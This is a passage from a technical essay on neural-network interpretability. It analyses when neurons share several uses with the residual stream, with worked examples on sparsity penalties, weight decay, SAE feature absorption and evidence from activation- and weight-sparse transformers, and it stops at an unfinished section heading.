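That exact result requires equal frequencies. Suppose B makes up only a tenth of {B, D}, while A and C remain equally common. The benefit of firing on B then outweighs the penalty up to a $\lambda$ of 3.25, but the benefit of firing on A does so only up to 1.386. Between those values, the best neuron fires on B alone, so a strong enough penalty can still produce a neuron with one use. Below 1.386, the shared neuron remains the best choice.

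The stream's bit makes this difference because it adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty applies to MLP activity, and the token's encoding and the outputs of attention layers reach the stream without any MLP neuron firing. If a second neuron had to supply the bit, it would fire on half of all inputs and raise the total penalty to $\lambda$. Three neurons for A, B and C, with none firing for D, would achieve the same zero loss with a lower penalty of $3\lambda/4$.

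Under a sparsity penalty, joint encoding differs from ordinary superposition mainly because it combines one neuron with the residual stream and so requires no extra firings. Codes that combine several neurons do require extra firings, so the penalty discourages them when there are enough neurons to do without them.

### Adding two bits is enough

Earlier, a reader such as $R_2$ needed a threshold to respond to a neuron and a token together. The output layer can manage without one, because softmax compares the tokens' scores. Let $s$ be +1 for {A, C} and −1 for {B, D}, and let $t$ be +1 if the neuron fires and −1 if not. Set the logits to

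$$\ell_A = \beta(s+t), \quad \ell_B = \beta(-s+t), \quad \ell_C = \beta(s-t), \quad \ell_D = \beta(-s-t)$$

On A, both $s$ and $t$ are +1, so the four logits are $2\beta$, 0, 0 and $-2\beta$. The right token gets probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})^2$, which is 0.995 at $\beta = 3$. By symmetry, the right token is equally likely on the other three features, so the loss approaches zero as $\beta$ grows.

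One-layer transformers work this way. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a neuron in such a model affects only the logits, and does so linearly apart from normalisation. Only what the token and the attention layer add to the same logits can therefore separate the neuron's uses.

The four-run test would miss this version of a joint encoding if it measured logit differences. Switching on the neuron raises $\ell_A - \ell_C$ by $4\beta$ whether the stream indicates {A, C} or {B, D}, so the contrast is zero. The neuron promotes the same two tokens in every context, and the stream determines which of them the model predicts. Its effect on the output is hard to distinguish from that of a neuron whose single function is to promote a set of tokens, and only its unrelated inputs suggest that it has two uses.

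### The penalty counts firings, not meanings

If the model instead has two neurons, one for A and one for B, and the bit stays in the stream, the loss is again zero. Each neuron fires a quarter of the time, so the total penalty is $\lambda/2$, the same as for the single shared neuron. The penalty depends on how often neurons fire, not on how many meanings each one has.

A shortage of neurons breaks the tie in favour of sharing. Suppose a layer has 1,500 neurons and there are 1,000 pairs of uses like A and B. To handle all 2,000 uses, at least 500 neurons must take two each, or some must take more. Without sharing, the model has to give up 500 uses and accept a higher loss. Elhage and colleagues saw one sign of such a shortage in their study of activation functions. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger model had several, each for particular hexadecimal characters.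 Hexadecimal text is one broad function, however, so this example doesn't show unrelated uses separating.

Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that many training runs include, can also break the tie. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, start from the fact that dividing a ReLU neuron's reading weights by a constant and multiplying its writing weights by the same constant changes nothing in its output. Weight decay therefore settles where the two have equal length. For a neuron with reading vector $r$ and writing vector $w$, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

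$$\lVert r\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2 = 2\,\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert$$

Let A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and let each use require an output of length 1.

- **Two neurons:** each has $\lVert r\rVert = \lVert w\rVert = 1$ and costs 2, for a total of 4.
- **One shared neuron, same output direction:** it reads the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, and costs $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$.
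- **One shared neuron, perpendicular outputs:** it also has to write a sum of length $\sqrt{2}$, so it costs $2 \cdot \sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2} = 4$, and the tie returns.

Weight decay thus favours sharing a neuron if one output direction can serve both uses, as in the two-phrase circuit. This comparison leaves out the weights of the later components that read the output, which also add to the penalty. Shenouda and colleagues prove a related result for neurons with several outputs: weight decay favours neurons that contribute to every output over separate sets of neurons for each. Their result concerns a neuron that detects one thing used by several outputs, whereas the neuron here detects two things that share an output direction.

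### How a network can avoid the penalty

The same rescaling lets a network lower an L1 penalty without changing what it computes. If a neuron's reading weights and offset shrink to a tenth of their size and its writing weights grow tenfold, its L1 penalty also falls to a tenth. The L1 term sets no limit on how far this can go.

Weight decay discourages this rescaling because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which would rise from 2 to 100.01 for a neuron whose reading and writing vectors both start at length 1. Sparse autoencoders commonly prevent the rescaling by fixing the length of the dictionary directions, and Bricken and colleagues define theirs as unit vectors. A penalty that counts firings, like the one in the four-feature example, is unaffected by the rescaling.

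Graded activations also weaken the original example, in which the neuron could only be on or off. Let it take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on A, B, C and D, and number the tokens $k$ = 0 to 3 in the same order. With logits

$$\ell_k = \beta\left(ka - \tfrac{k^2}{2}\right)$$

an activation of $a = 2$ gives $\beta$ times 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so C wins. At $\beta = 10$ its probability is about 0.987. A single neuron can then separate all four features without help from the stream.

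Such a code depends on precise activation values, and interference along the neuron's writing direction could turn one value into another. Its average activation of 1.5 also incurs a large L1 penalty unless the network shrinks it. Still, the code shows that a real neuron firing for two features is not necessarily ambiguous on its own. Researchers would have to check whether the two uses have different typical strengths before concluding that a reader needs the residual stream to tell them apart.

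### Features hidden in weak activations

The rescaling problem appeared in practice when Elhage and colleagues designed an activation function to discourage superposition. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share of the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

If one of four neurons has an input of 4 and the others have 0, that neuron's output is close to 4. If all four have an input of 1, each output is only $\frac{1}{4}$. Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore shrinks it, while a feature on a single neuron stays nearly the same size.

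SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but it hurt performance as much as making the model 30% to 50% smaller. An extra normalisation step directly after SoLU restored the lost performance. The researchers then spent one or two minutes per neuron, without knowing which model it came from, looking for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. The difference was much smaller in a 64-layer model, at 42% against 33%.

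Part of the recovered performance seems to come from superposition that the test couldn't detect. When SoLU shrinks a vector because its features are spread out, normalisation enlarges it again. The researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with those words. The check was informal, and the person sorting the examples knew which were which.

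Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, because training that favours large, clean activations can leave the weak ones mixed.

The hidden features are in ordinary superposition, because they are spread across many neurons in the same layer. A joint encoding doesn't require weak activations, since $N$ fires at full strength for both of its phrases. A neuron with two equally strong uses would therefore fit joint encoding better than it would fit the pattern in the SoLU models.

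One observation from the same models is evidence against joint encoding. Three early neurons each responded to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). If the residual stream already encoded the language, one neuron for "die" would have been enough, because later components could have used the stream to tell the three cases apart. Instead, these models used a separate neuron for "die" in each language, at least in the firings the researchers examined.

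### Two features on one neuron by chance

A neuron can also acquire two uses when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the network's random initial weights. A preliminary report by the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the process in a small autoencoder that computes $\text{ReLU}(WW^{\top}x)$. The autoencoder has at least as many hidden neurons, $m$, as features, $n$, and is trained with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Each training input contains one feature.

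Row $W_i$ of the weight matrix holds feature $i$'s weights on all the hidden neurons. Two forces act on each weight. Training to reproduce the feature makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while L1 shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate. Leaving out constant factors, a weight grows only if its size is above

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

As the feature becomes better represented, $\lVert W_i\rVert$ approaches 1 and this threshold rises, until only the largest weight survives. The feature ends up on whichever neuron happened to respond to it most at the start.

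Two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting with the same favourite neuron. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its place there. If the signs are opposite, both can stay. Opposite signs occur half the time, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons out of 256, and four even out of 4,096. Experiments across that range of neuron counts matched the formula closely. Avoiding accidental sharing would take roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

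Again, a feature on a shared neuron has the same reconstruction error and L1 penalty as a feature with its own neuron, so training creates no pressure to undo the sharing. The L1 penalty pushes each feature onto a single neuron, and two features sometimes end up on the same one by chance, not because the penalty favours sharing.

These neurons differ from a joint encoding because their two uses have activations of opposite sign, which the final ReLU can separate, whereas $N$ has the same activation for both phrases. The report also mentions that context could distinguish two features that never occur in the same setting. That would be a joint encoding, and it suggests how one might arise even when there are enough neurons. Two features could come to share a neuron by chance, and if the residual stream already distinguished them, training would have no reason to move them to separate neurons.

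A commenter objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that shared neurons would become much rarer or vanish if features did occur together. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. Joint encodings depend on a similar assumption about contexts.

The report also proposes a way to undo accidental sharing. Researchers would duplicate the neuron, halve both copies' outgoing weights, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. If each copy then took over one feature, the original sharing had no lasting advantage. Researchers could try the same procedure on a suspected joint encoding, but if the copies stayed shared, that might only mean that neither arrangement was better.

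### When one unit absorbs another's feature

A third effect occurs in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and requires features that occur together. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE unit for Gemma-2-2B that responds to most words starting with S but not to "short". A second unit, for the word "short", fires instead and also writes part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that part eliminated the second unit's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

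Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they prove why a sparsity penalty encourages it. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short". Every input with $f_2$ also has $f_1$. Two SAE units read and write as follows:

| | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Unit 2 | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

With $\delta = 0$, each unit has its own feature. With $\delta = 1$, the second unit writes both features on "short" and the first stays silent. The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, but the average L1 penalty is proportional to

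$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability of $f_1$ alone. Full absorption therefore saves $p_{11}$. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the broad feature is present on 25% of inputs and the narrow one on 5%, always together with the broad one. Absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25, and the trained SAE did learn the absorbed version. When the features were independent, it recovered each one separately.

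Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so a shortage of units can't be the main cause. Absorption therefore differs from the sharing that limited width produces.

A more general result connects such merging to how often features coincide. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study idealised SAEs with a limit on the number of active units. A unit that writes two concepts at once covers both for the price of one firing. In an example with three concepts and two units that may both be active, replacing the unit for concept $j$ with one for $i$ and $j$ together lowers the error only if

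$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. If the concepts never occur together, the left side is zero and merging them cannot help.

In the four-feature example, A and B can share a neuron because they never occur together and the stream indicates which one is present. An SAE unit that merges concepts instead needs them to occur together, because it writes all of them every time it fires. It needs no context to select one, but its output is wrong if only one is present. Full absorption avoids this error because every "short" starts with S.

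A sparsity penalty on a language model's own neurons could still produce something similar to absorption. If the current token is "short", later components can already infer its first letter from the residual stream, so a neuron for "starts with S" could stay silent and avoid the penalty for firing. The neuron would have only one use, but anything reading the neuron would need to know the token to interpret its silence.

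## When does sparsity give neurons with one meaning?

Some small language models trained to be sparse have neurons that mostly seem to respond to one thing. Researchers made these models sparse by limiting either how many neurons are active at each token or how many weights are nonzero. These models are the best evidence against widespread joint encoding. The calculations about penalties show that sharing a neuron can lower the loss, but not that trained models do share neurons.

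### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

In *Sparse Transformer*, Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov and Elena Tutubalina put the limit on activity inside the model. Each MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

so at most $K$ neurons per layer write to the residual stream at any token. The models have five layers and a stream of 256 dimensions. They learned to predict TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. The researchers trained 35 models, covering seven widths (from 1 to 64 times the stream's dimension) and five limits ($K$ = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired.

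Their main model has width 32 and $K$ = 8, so at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are active at once. To measure how interpretable its neurons are, they picked 100 at random. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly, then used only that description to predict whether the neuron fires on each of 20 new examples. The neuron fires on ten of them, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

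| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, width 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, width 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, width 32 | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, width 32, $K$ = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

At equal width, the limit on activity raised the score by 0.20. Making the dense model eight times wider raised it by only 0.06, and the two intervals overlap, so width alone has little effect. The table contains no narrow sparse model, so it doesn't show whether the limit would raise the score without the extra width.

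The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One neuron responds to planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story, and another to loud noises. If 14% of the model's neurons had no such concept, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Small groups of these neurons are enough for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping 11 neurons and setting all the others to zero preserves 95% of that probability, while removing only those 11 leaves 20% of the original probability. Across 16 prompts, the median group that preserved 95% had 12 neurons. One prompt needed 49, and another did not reach 95% with 50.

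The small circuits are less informative than the scores. At most 40 neurons in the whole model can be active at a token, so the design favours small circuits. The attention layers also remain intact and could supply context that a joint encoding needs. In one case, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the word's probability, so other neurons must also be able to produce the prediction.

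The limit on activity costs little in prediction quality. With $M$ for the width, the loss of the 35 models roughly follows

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. But some of the extra neurons are dead, meaning they fire less than once in a million tokens. The share of dead neurons is 3.5% in the main model, 15.7% at width 64 with $K$ = 16, and 22.9% at width 64 with $K$ = 8. The widest and sparsest model still has about 1.6 times as many live neurons as the main one.

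This design allows joint encodings, because the models train on ordinary text prediction and later layers can read everything in the residual stream. TopK also provides a threshold that a reader can use. In the two-phrase example, a reader that adds $N$ and "learning" gets 2 when both are present and 1 when only one is. If the weakest of the eight active neurons in its layer has an activation of 1.5, the reader fires only when both are present. Most of the models' neurons nevertheless have a readable meaning without joint encodings, which fits the earlier calculation that a limit on activity favors neither shared nor separate neurons when there are enough neurons.

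### When most of the weights are zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. They also limited activity, but much less strictly, leaving about 1 in 4 activations nonzero.

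In a transformer with sparse weights, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would replace those few connections with many, so the choice of coordinates matters in a way it doesn't in an ordinary transformer. It is therefore reasonable to ask what a single coordinate means.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performs well when everything outside it stays at its average activation. Circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Removing a circuit from the sparse model made it much worse at the corresponding task.

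One circuit predicts whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It separates the job into two signals:

- **A quote detector:** this neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind.
- **A quote-type neuron:** this neuron in the same layer is positive on a double quotation mark and negative on a single one.

An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. (A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the stream.)

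The quote detector doesn't indicate which mark occurred, just as $N$ doesn't indicate which phrase occurred. With a joint encoding, the attention head could have got the quote type from the opening token's own encoding, which is already in the stream. Instead, a second neuron writes the quote type as a separate signal. This is a clear example of the alternative to joint encoding, in which a later component combines two neurons that each have one meaning. It isn't a failed joint encoding, because the detector has one broad function rather than two unrelated ones.

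Weight sparsity might favour neurons with one meaning because they can need fewer connections, as the two-phrase example suggests. If each feature has its own coordinate in the stream, a shared neuron needs four connections to read the words and one to write its output. The two later readers need two connections each, one to read the neuron's output and one to read the current token, which makes nine in total. With separate neurons, each phrase needs four connections, two to read its words, one to write the output and one for its reader, which makes eight in total.

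The difference is small, but it removes an advantage that joint encoding has under a limit on activity, where reading extra context from the stream requires no extra firing. Under a limit on nonzero weights, reading that context requires an extra weight. Neurons are also less scarce, because researchers can widen the model without adding nonzero weights. When Gao and colleagues did this, the loss fell and the circuits shrank.

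Weight-sparse models still have some polysemantic neurons. Gao and colleagues checked what the nodes in their string circuit do on all kinds of code and found that only some have exactly one meaning. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other work. The string circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections. The circuit uses nine of them, and the other 32 could serve other functions.

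### Testing sparse models on all text

A circuit for a single task can't show whether its neurons have other uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on a broad sample of text. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short program $f$ that marks the tokens where the weight matters. They then restored the weight only at the marked tokens and computed

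$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

where $\text{CE}_0$ is the original loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored at the marked tokens. A good program has a recovery of at least 0.75, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 0.25. It also has to mark no more than half of all tokens, and to work on text that the language model did not see when writing it.

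By the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. The programs can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to something more abstract would fail even if it had one clear role. Sparse models did much better on this test, but the results don't show that most of their weights have one meaning.

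Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a neuron that fires on numbers. The programs for its nine incoming weights include separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the story model that responds to verbs of speech has incoming weights that play five kinds of role. Some activate it on words such as "shouted", while others suppress it on verbs of thinking. Different incoming connections can thus serve one function, and a method that sorts a neuron's firings by their cause might split that function into several.

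Pruning, the procedure that isolates a circuit, can also make a node look simpler than it is. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But one node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit and positive on male names in the full model. Another node detected questions only after pruning. The procedure even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task in which the model had to answer "is" after male names and "when" after female names.

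Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits. This concern about faithfulness applies to pruning, not to weight-sparse training, but it means that a node's role in a small circuit is weak evidence about its role in the full model. The problem is especially serious for a joint encoding, because pruning can remove both the neuron's second use and the context that a component reading the neuron depends on.

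In practice, the computation needed for training limits the method. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao gives the absence of interference weights as its main advantage but calls the models very expensive to train. According to Gao and colleagues, they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

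### Sparse copies of a trained layer

In an earlier experiment, a researcher tried to make the second MLP layer of a small TinyStories model sparse by training a student layer with four times as many neurons to reproduce its output. The training loss combined squared error with an L1 penalty on activity.

About 29% of the student's neurons had a writing direction that closely matched an original neuron's, or roughly one copy for every original neuron. These copies fired far more often than the other student neurons and were no easier to interpret than the originals. The remaining neurons were much easier to interpret, but the student relied mostly on the copies to reproduce the layer. Raising the penalty increased the error and left more neurons dead.

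Noa Nabeshima replied that the penalty had probably been too weak. Nabeshima had trained sparse layers with 20,000 neurons for a four-layer TinyStories model. Copying was common at low penalties in every layer but the first, and almost disappeared at the highest penalty. Nearly all the live neurons seemed interpretable at the two highest penalties.

The sparse layers also preserved most of the model's performance. The original model's loss was 1.13. The table shows the loss when Nabeshima removed one MLP layer or replaced it with its sparse version at the highest penalty.

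| Layer | Loss without the layer | Loss with the sparse version | Share of the lost performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.72 | 1.24 | 96% |
| Second | 1.84 | 1.18 | 93% |
| Third | 1.56 | 1.21 | 81% |
| Fourth | 2.07 | 1.26 | 86% |

The replacement is less exact than the percentages make it look, since replacing only the fourth layer still raised the model's loss by 0.13, or about 12%. Nabeshima also judged the neurons informally and warned that neurons trained on such simple stories may be unusually easy to interpret. Still, the reply shows that training a sparse student doesn't always result in copying.

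A copy can also be more selective than the neuron it copies. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the transcoder features that match a neuron typically fire about a third as often as the neuron. The missing firings could be weak ones or belong to a second use, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

Like a transcoder, such a student only has to match one layer's output, so it can't show whether the original model benefits from joint encoding. *Sparse Transformer* and the weight-sparse models are more relevant because all their layers were trained together.

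### Why one active neuron is not enough

These results seem to conflict with those of Bricken and colleagues, who found polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron could be active. The experiments differ in several ways:

| Experiment | What is sparse | Trained to | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One active neuron | Predict text | Neurons could still be polysemantic |
| *Sparse Transformer* | 8 of 8,192 neurons active | Predict text | Mean score of 0.866 |
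| Gao and colleagues | About 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero | Predict text | Some nodes have exactly one meaning |
| First student layer | L1 penalty on activity | Reproduce a layer | 29% of neurons were copies |
| Nabeshima | L1 penalty, highest setting | Reproduce a layer | Almost no copies |

The loss function can't explain the conflict, since the first three experiments all trained models to predict text. Bricken and colleagues say polysemantic neurons arise because an ambiguous neuron can improve predictions more than a specific one, and this reason applies to all three experiments. Squared error did not prevent polysemantic neurons in the first student layer either, because the student was copying neurons that were already polysemantic.

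The number of active neurons probably matters more. Suppose a text has one of ten topics and each word has one of ten grammatical roles, with all 100 combinations equally likely and each followed by its own token. A layer has 20 neurons. If only one can be active at a time, the layer can reduce the loss by at most $\ln 20 = 3.0$ of the $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats. To achieve this, each neuron has to be active for five combinations. Ten neurons that each represent one topic would be easier to interpret but reduce the loss by only 2.3 nats.

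If two neurons can be active at a token, a layer can represent ten topics with ten neurons and ten roles with another ten. These twenty neurons can identify all 100 combinations while each has one meaning. If only one neuron can be active, it has to represent everything the layer adds at that token, whereas a limit of eight lets different neurons represent different properties. Allowing more active neurons can therefore make each one easier to interpret, until features begin to spread over overlapping groups of neurons.

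The best limit on the number of active neurons also depends on how sparse the weights are. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the balance between circuit size and loss, but too much made it worse. With sparser weights, more neurons could be active before their features became polysemantic.

A layer's width determines whether it has enough neurons to give each property its own. The main model in *Sparse Transformer* has 8,192 neurons per layer for children's stories, which contain far fewer subjects than ordinary web text. Gao and colleagues used Python code, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Simple text may explain part of the gain from sparsity, but it can't explain all of it, because dense models trained on the same stories scored much lower. The gain could therefore shrink on broader text. It could also shrink in larger models, as it did with SoLU.

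The standards of success also differ. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model *fully* monosemantic. They give no width or score for the models with one active neuron, so nobody can compare those models directly with the others. A mean score of 0.866 is compatible with many polysemantic neurons, and Gao and colleagues report some.

### What an automated score can miss

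The score in *Sparse Transformer* measures how well a short description predicts a neuron's firing, so a neuron can score highly without having one meaning. The description "fires at the end of 'San Francisco' or 'machine learning'" would predict $N$'s firing correctly on every example, and $N$ would score 1.0 despite having two unrelated uses.

Leaving one use out of the description may lower the score only slightly. The neuron fires on half of the examples, so if a share $q$ of those firings belongs to the missing use and every other prediction is correct, the score is $1 - q/2$. Missing a use that accounts for 10% of firings lowers the score only to 0.95. A mean of 0.866 could result if every neuron had a missing use that accounted for 27% of its firings, or if every neuron had one meaning and GPT-4o-mini made ordinary mistakes.

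A rare use might not appear in the sample. Foote found a GPT-2 neuron with one use almost 50 times as common as another. A random sample of ten firings would exclude the rarer use about 82% of the time. GPT-4o-mini writes the descriptions from the strongest firings, so they are even more likely to omit a rare use if it also activates the neuron weakly.

*Sparse Transformer* also samples firings in proportion to their strength, which can hide mixed activity at low levels. One neuron that the researchers inspected fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". At about a tenth of its maximum, it also fires on the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away".

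Examining strong firings is less of a problem when looking for joint encodings like $N$, which fires equally strongly for both of its phrases. If such neurons were common and their two uses about equally frequent, the inspection of 20 neurons should have revealed some. That inspection is better evidence than the automated score that such neurons are not common. But it showed only 12 contexts per neuron, and a use that accounts for 10% of a neuron's firings would be absent from 12 random firings about 28% of the time.

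A better test would start with a random sample of all the neuron's firings, weak and strong. Researchers could group the firings by cause, describe each group separately, and try new inputs to see whether one broader function covers all the groups. If the neuron has two unrelated uses, they could then apply the four-run test to a later neuron.

With TopK, the experiment would also have to hold the later layer's cut-off fixed. Otherwise, a change of context could push the later neuron out of the top eight by activating its competitors, even if the later neuron doesn't combine the context with the first neuron's activation to distinguish that neuron's uses. If the first neuron's effect on the later one still depended on context with the cut-off fixed, and removing the connection raised the loss only for the matching use, the automated score would have missed a joint encoding.

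Running this test on wide and narrow models would also separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of having plenty of neurons. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, including one with $K$ = 8 and only 256 neurons per layer. If limiting activity is enough to give neurons one meaning, that model should contain few neurons with unrelated uses. If the limit works only when neurons are plentiful, the model should contain many more such neurons than the one with 8,192 neurons per layer. The four-run test would then show whether later layers use the residual stream to tell those uses apart.

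## How many features does a layer have if its neurons share work with the residual stream?

If a neuron has a different function in each context, a layer can have more functions than neurons. The number of features then depends on whether one counts neurons, their functions or the contexts that separate those functions. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers discuss as a network's capacity, including the number of features per dimension and the number of functions the weights can specify.

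### Two neurons in three contexts

Suppose that every text is about law, chemistry or sport, and that the residual stream holds a feature for each subject. A layer has two neurons that either fire or don't, with these uses:

| | Legal text | Chemistry text | Sports text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | case citation | molecular formula | match score |
| Neuron 2 | name of a court | name of a solvent | name of a stadium |

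A neuron can have a different function in each context that the stream can distinguish, so $n$ neurons and $m$ contexts give up to $n \times m$ functions, or six in this example.

At most two of the six features can be active at any token, because only one context is present. Each neuron still carries at most one bit per token. Counting the context, the layer has 3 × 2² = 12 possible states, whereas six independent neurons would have 2⁶ = 64.

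Sharing does make fuller use of each neuron's one bit. If the contexts are equally common and each use occurs at 3% of the tokens in its context, a neuron with one use adds about 0.06 bits per token to what the context already indicates, and a neuron with three uses adds about 0.19.

Sharing neurons in this way requires more computation in the readers. If later components need six separate signals, they need six readers, each of which combines one neuron with one context and has a threshold. Suppose also that detecting each use takes two inputs, as it did for the two-word phrases.

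| | Neurons in the layer | Connections into and out of the layer's neurons | Connections into the readers | Total connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2 | 2 × (6 + 1) = 14 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 26 |
| Separate | 6 | 6 × (2 + 1) = 18 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 24 |

In general, the shared design needs $4nm + n$ connections and the separate design needs $4nm$. Sharing therefore saves neurons in this layer but no weights. If the readers only separate the uses, sharing doesn't save neurons overall either, since the shared design has eight in total and the separate design has six.

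The number of features also depends on what the decoder receives. Suppose a neuron fires for two uses that never occur together, each present on 5% of tokens. When the neuron fires, a decoder that receives only its activation can do no better than give each use a probability of ½, which explains only 47% of the variance in either use. A decoder that also receives the context explains all of it. If we call a feature recoverable when a decoder explains at least 90% of its variance, both features are recoverable with the context, but neither is recoverable from the neuron alone.

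In ordinary superposition, the kind of decoder can matter just as much. Shi and colleagues consider two independent features that share one dimension with opposite signs. If each is present 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder explains about 95% of the variance in each, but no linear decoder explains more than half. By the same 90% standard, the dimension holds two features with a ReLU decoder and none with a linear one.

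### Four places to count

Researchers can look for features in the neuron activations, in the vector that the MLP layer writes, in the residual stream after that vector has joined it, or in the layer's mapping from input to output. The neuron $N$, which fires for both "San Francisco" and "machine learning", looks different in each place:

| Place | What differs between the two phrases | Can $N$'s two uses appear as two features? |
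|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations | Nothing, unless other neurons differ | Only with the help of other neurons |
| MLP output | Nothing, unless other neurons write something different | Only with the help of other neurons |
| Stream after the addition | The tokens | Yes |
| Input-output map | The input, but not the output | Yes, but one feature works as well |

Training an SAE on the stream favors listing both uses, because the sparsity penalty is lower when one unit represents two features that occur together than when two units do. If $N$ and "learning" have perpendicular directions of length 1, a merged "machine learning" feature has an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ instead of a total of 2. The same applies to "San Francisco" if the dictionary has enough units.

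But a stream dictionary makes the same saving for any two features that often occur together, whether or not a later component combines them. So it can capture a joint encoding, but it can also list combinations that have no function in the model.

A transcoder doesn't need a separate feature for each of $N$'s two uses, since one feature that copies $N$ reproduces it exactly. Two features, one per phrase, are equally accurate except on mismatched pairs such as "San learning", where $N$ also fires. We therefore can't determine how many uses $N$ has by counting the features a transcoder finds.

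For the two neurons with three contexts, we would count two features in the activations and two in the output. In the stream, we would count five if the dictionary represents the neurons and contexts separately, and more if it merges them. In the input-output map, we could count anything from two to six.

None of these places includes the readers, so counting features there can't show that later layers separate the uses. A transcoder trained on the readers' layer could show more, because $R_1$ and $R_2$ normally write different vectors and the transcoder would need a separate feature for each.

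### Activation directions that later layers cannot detect

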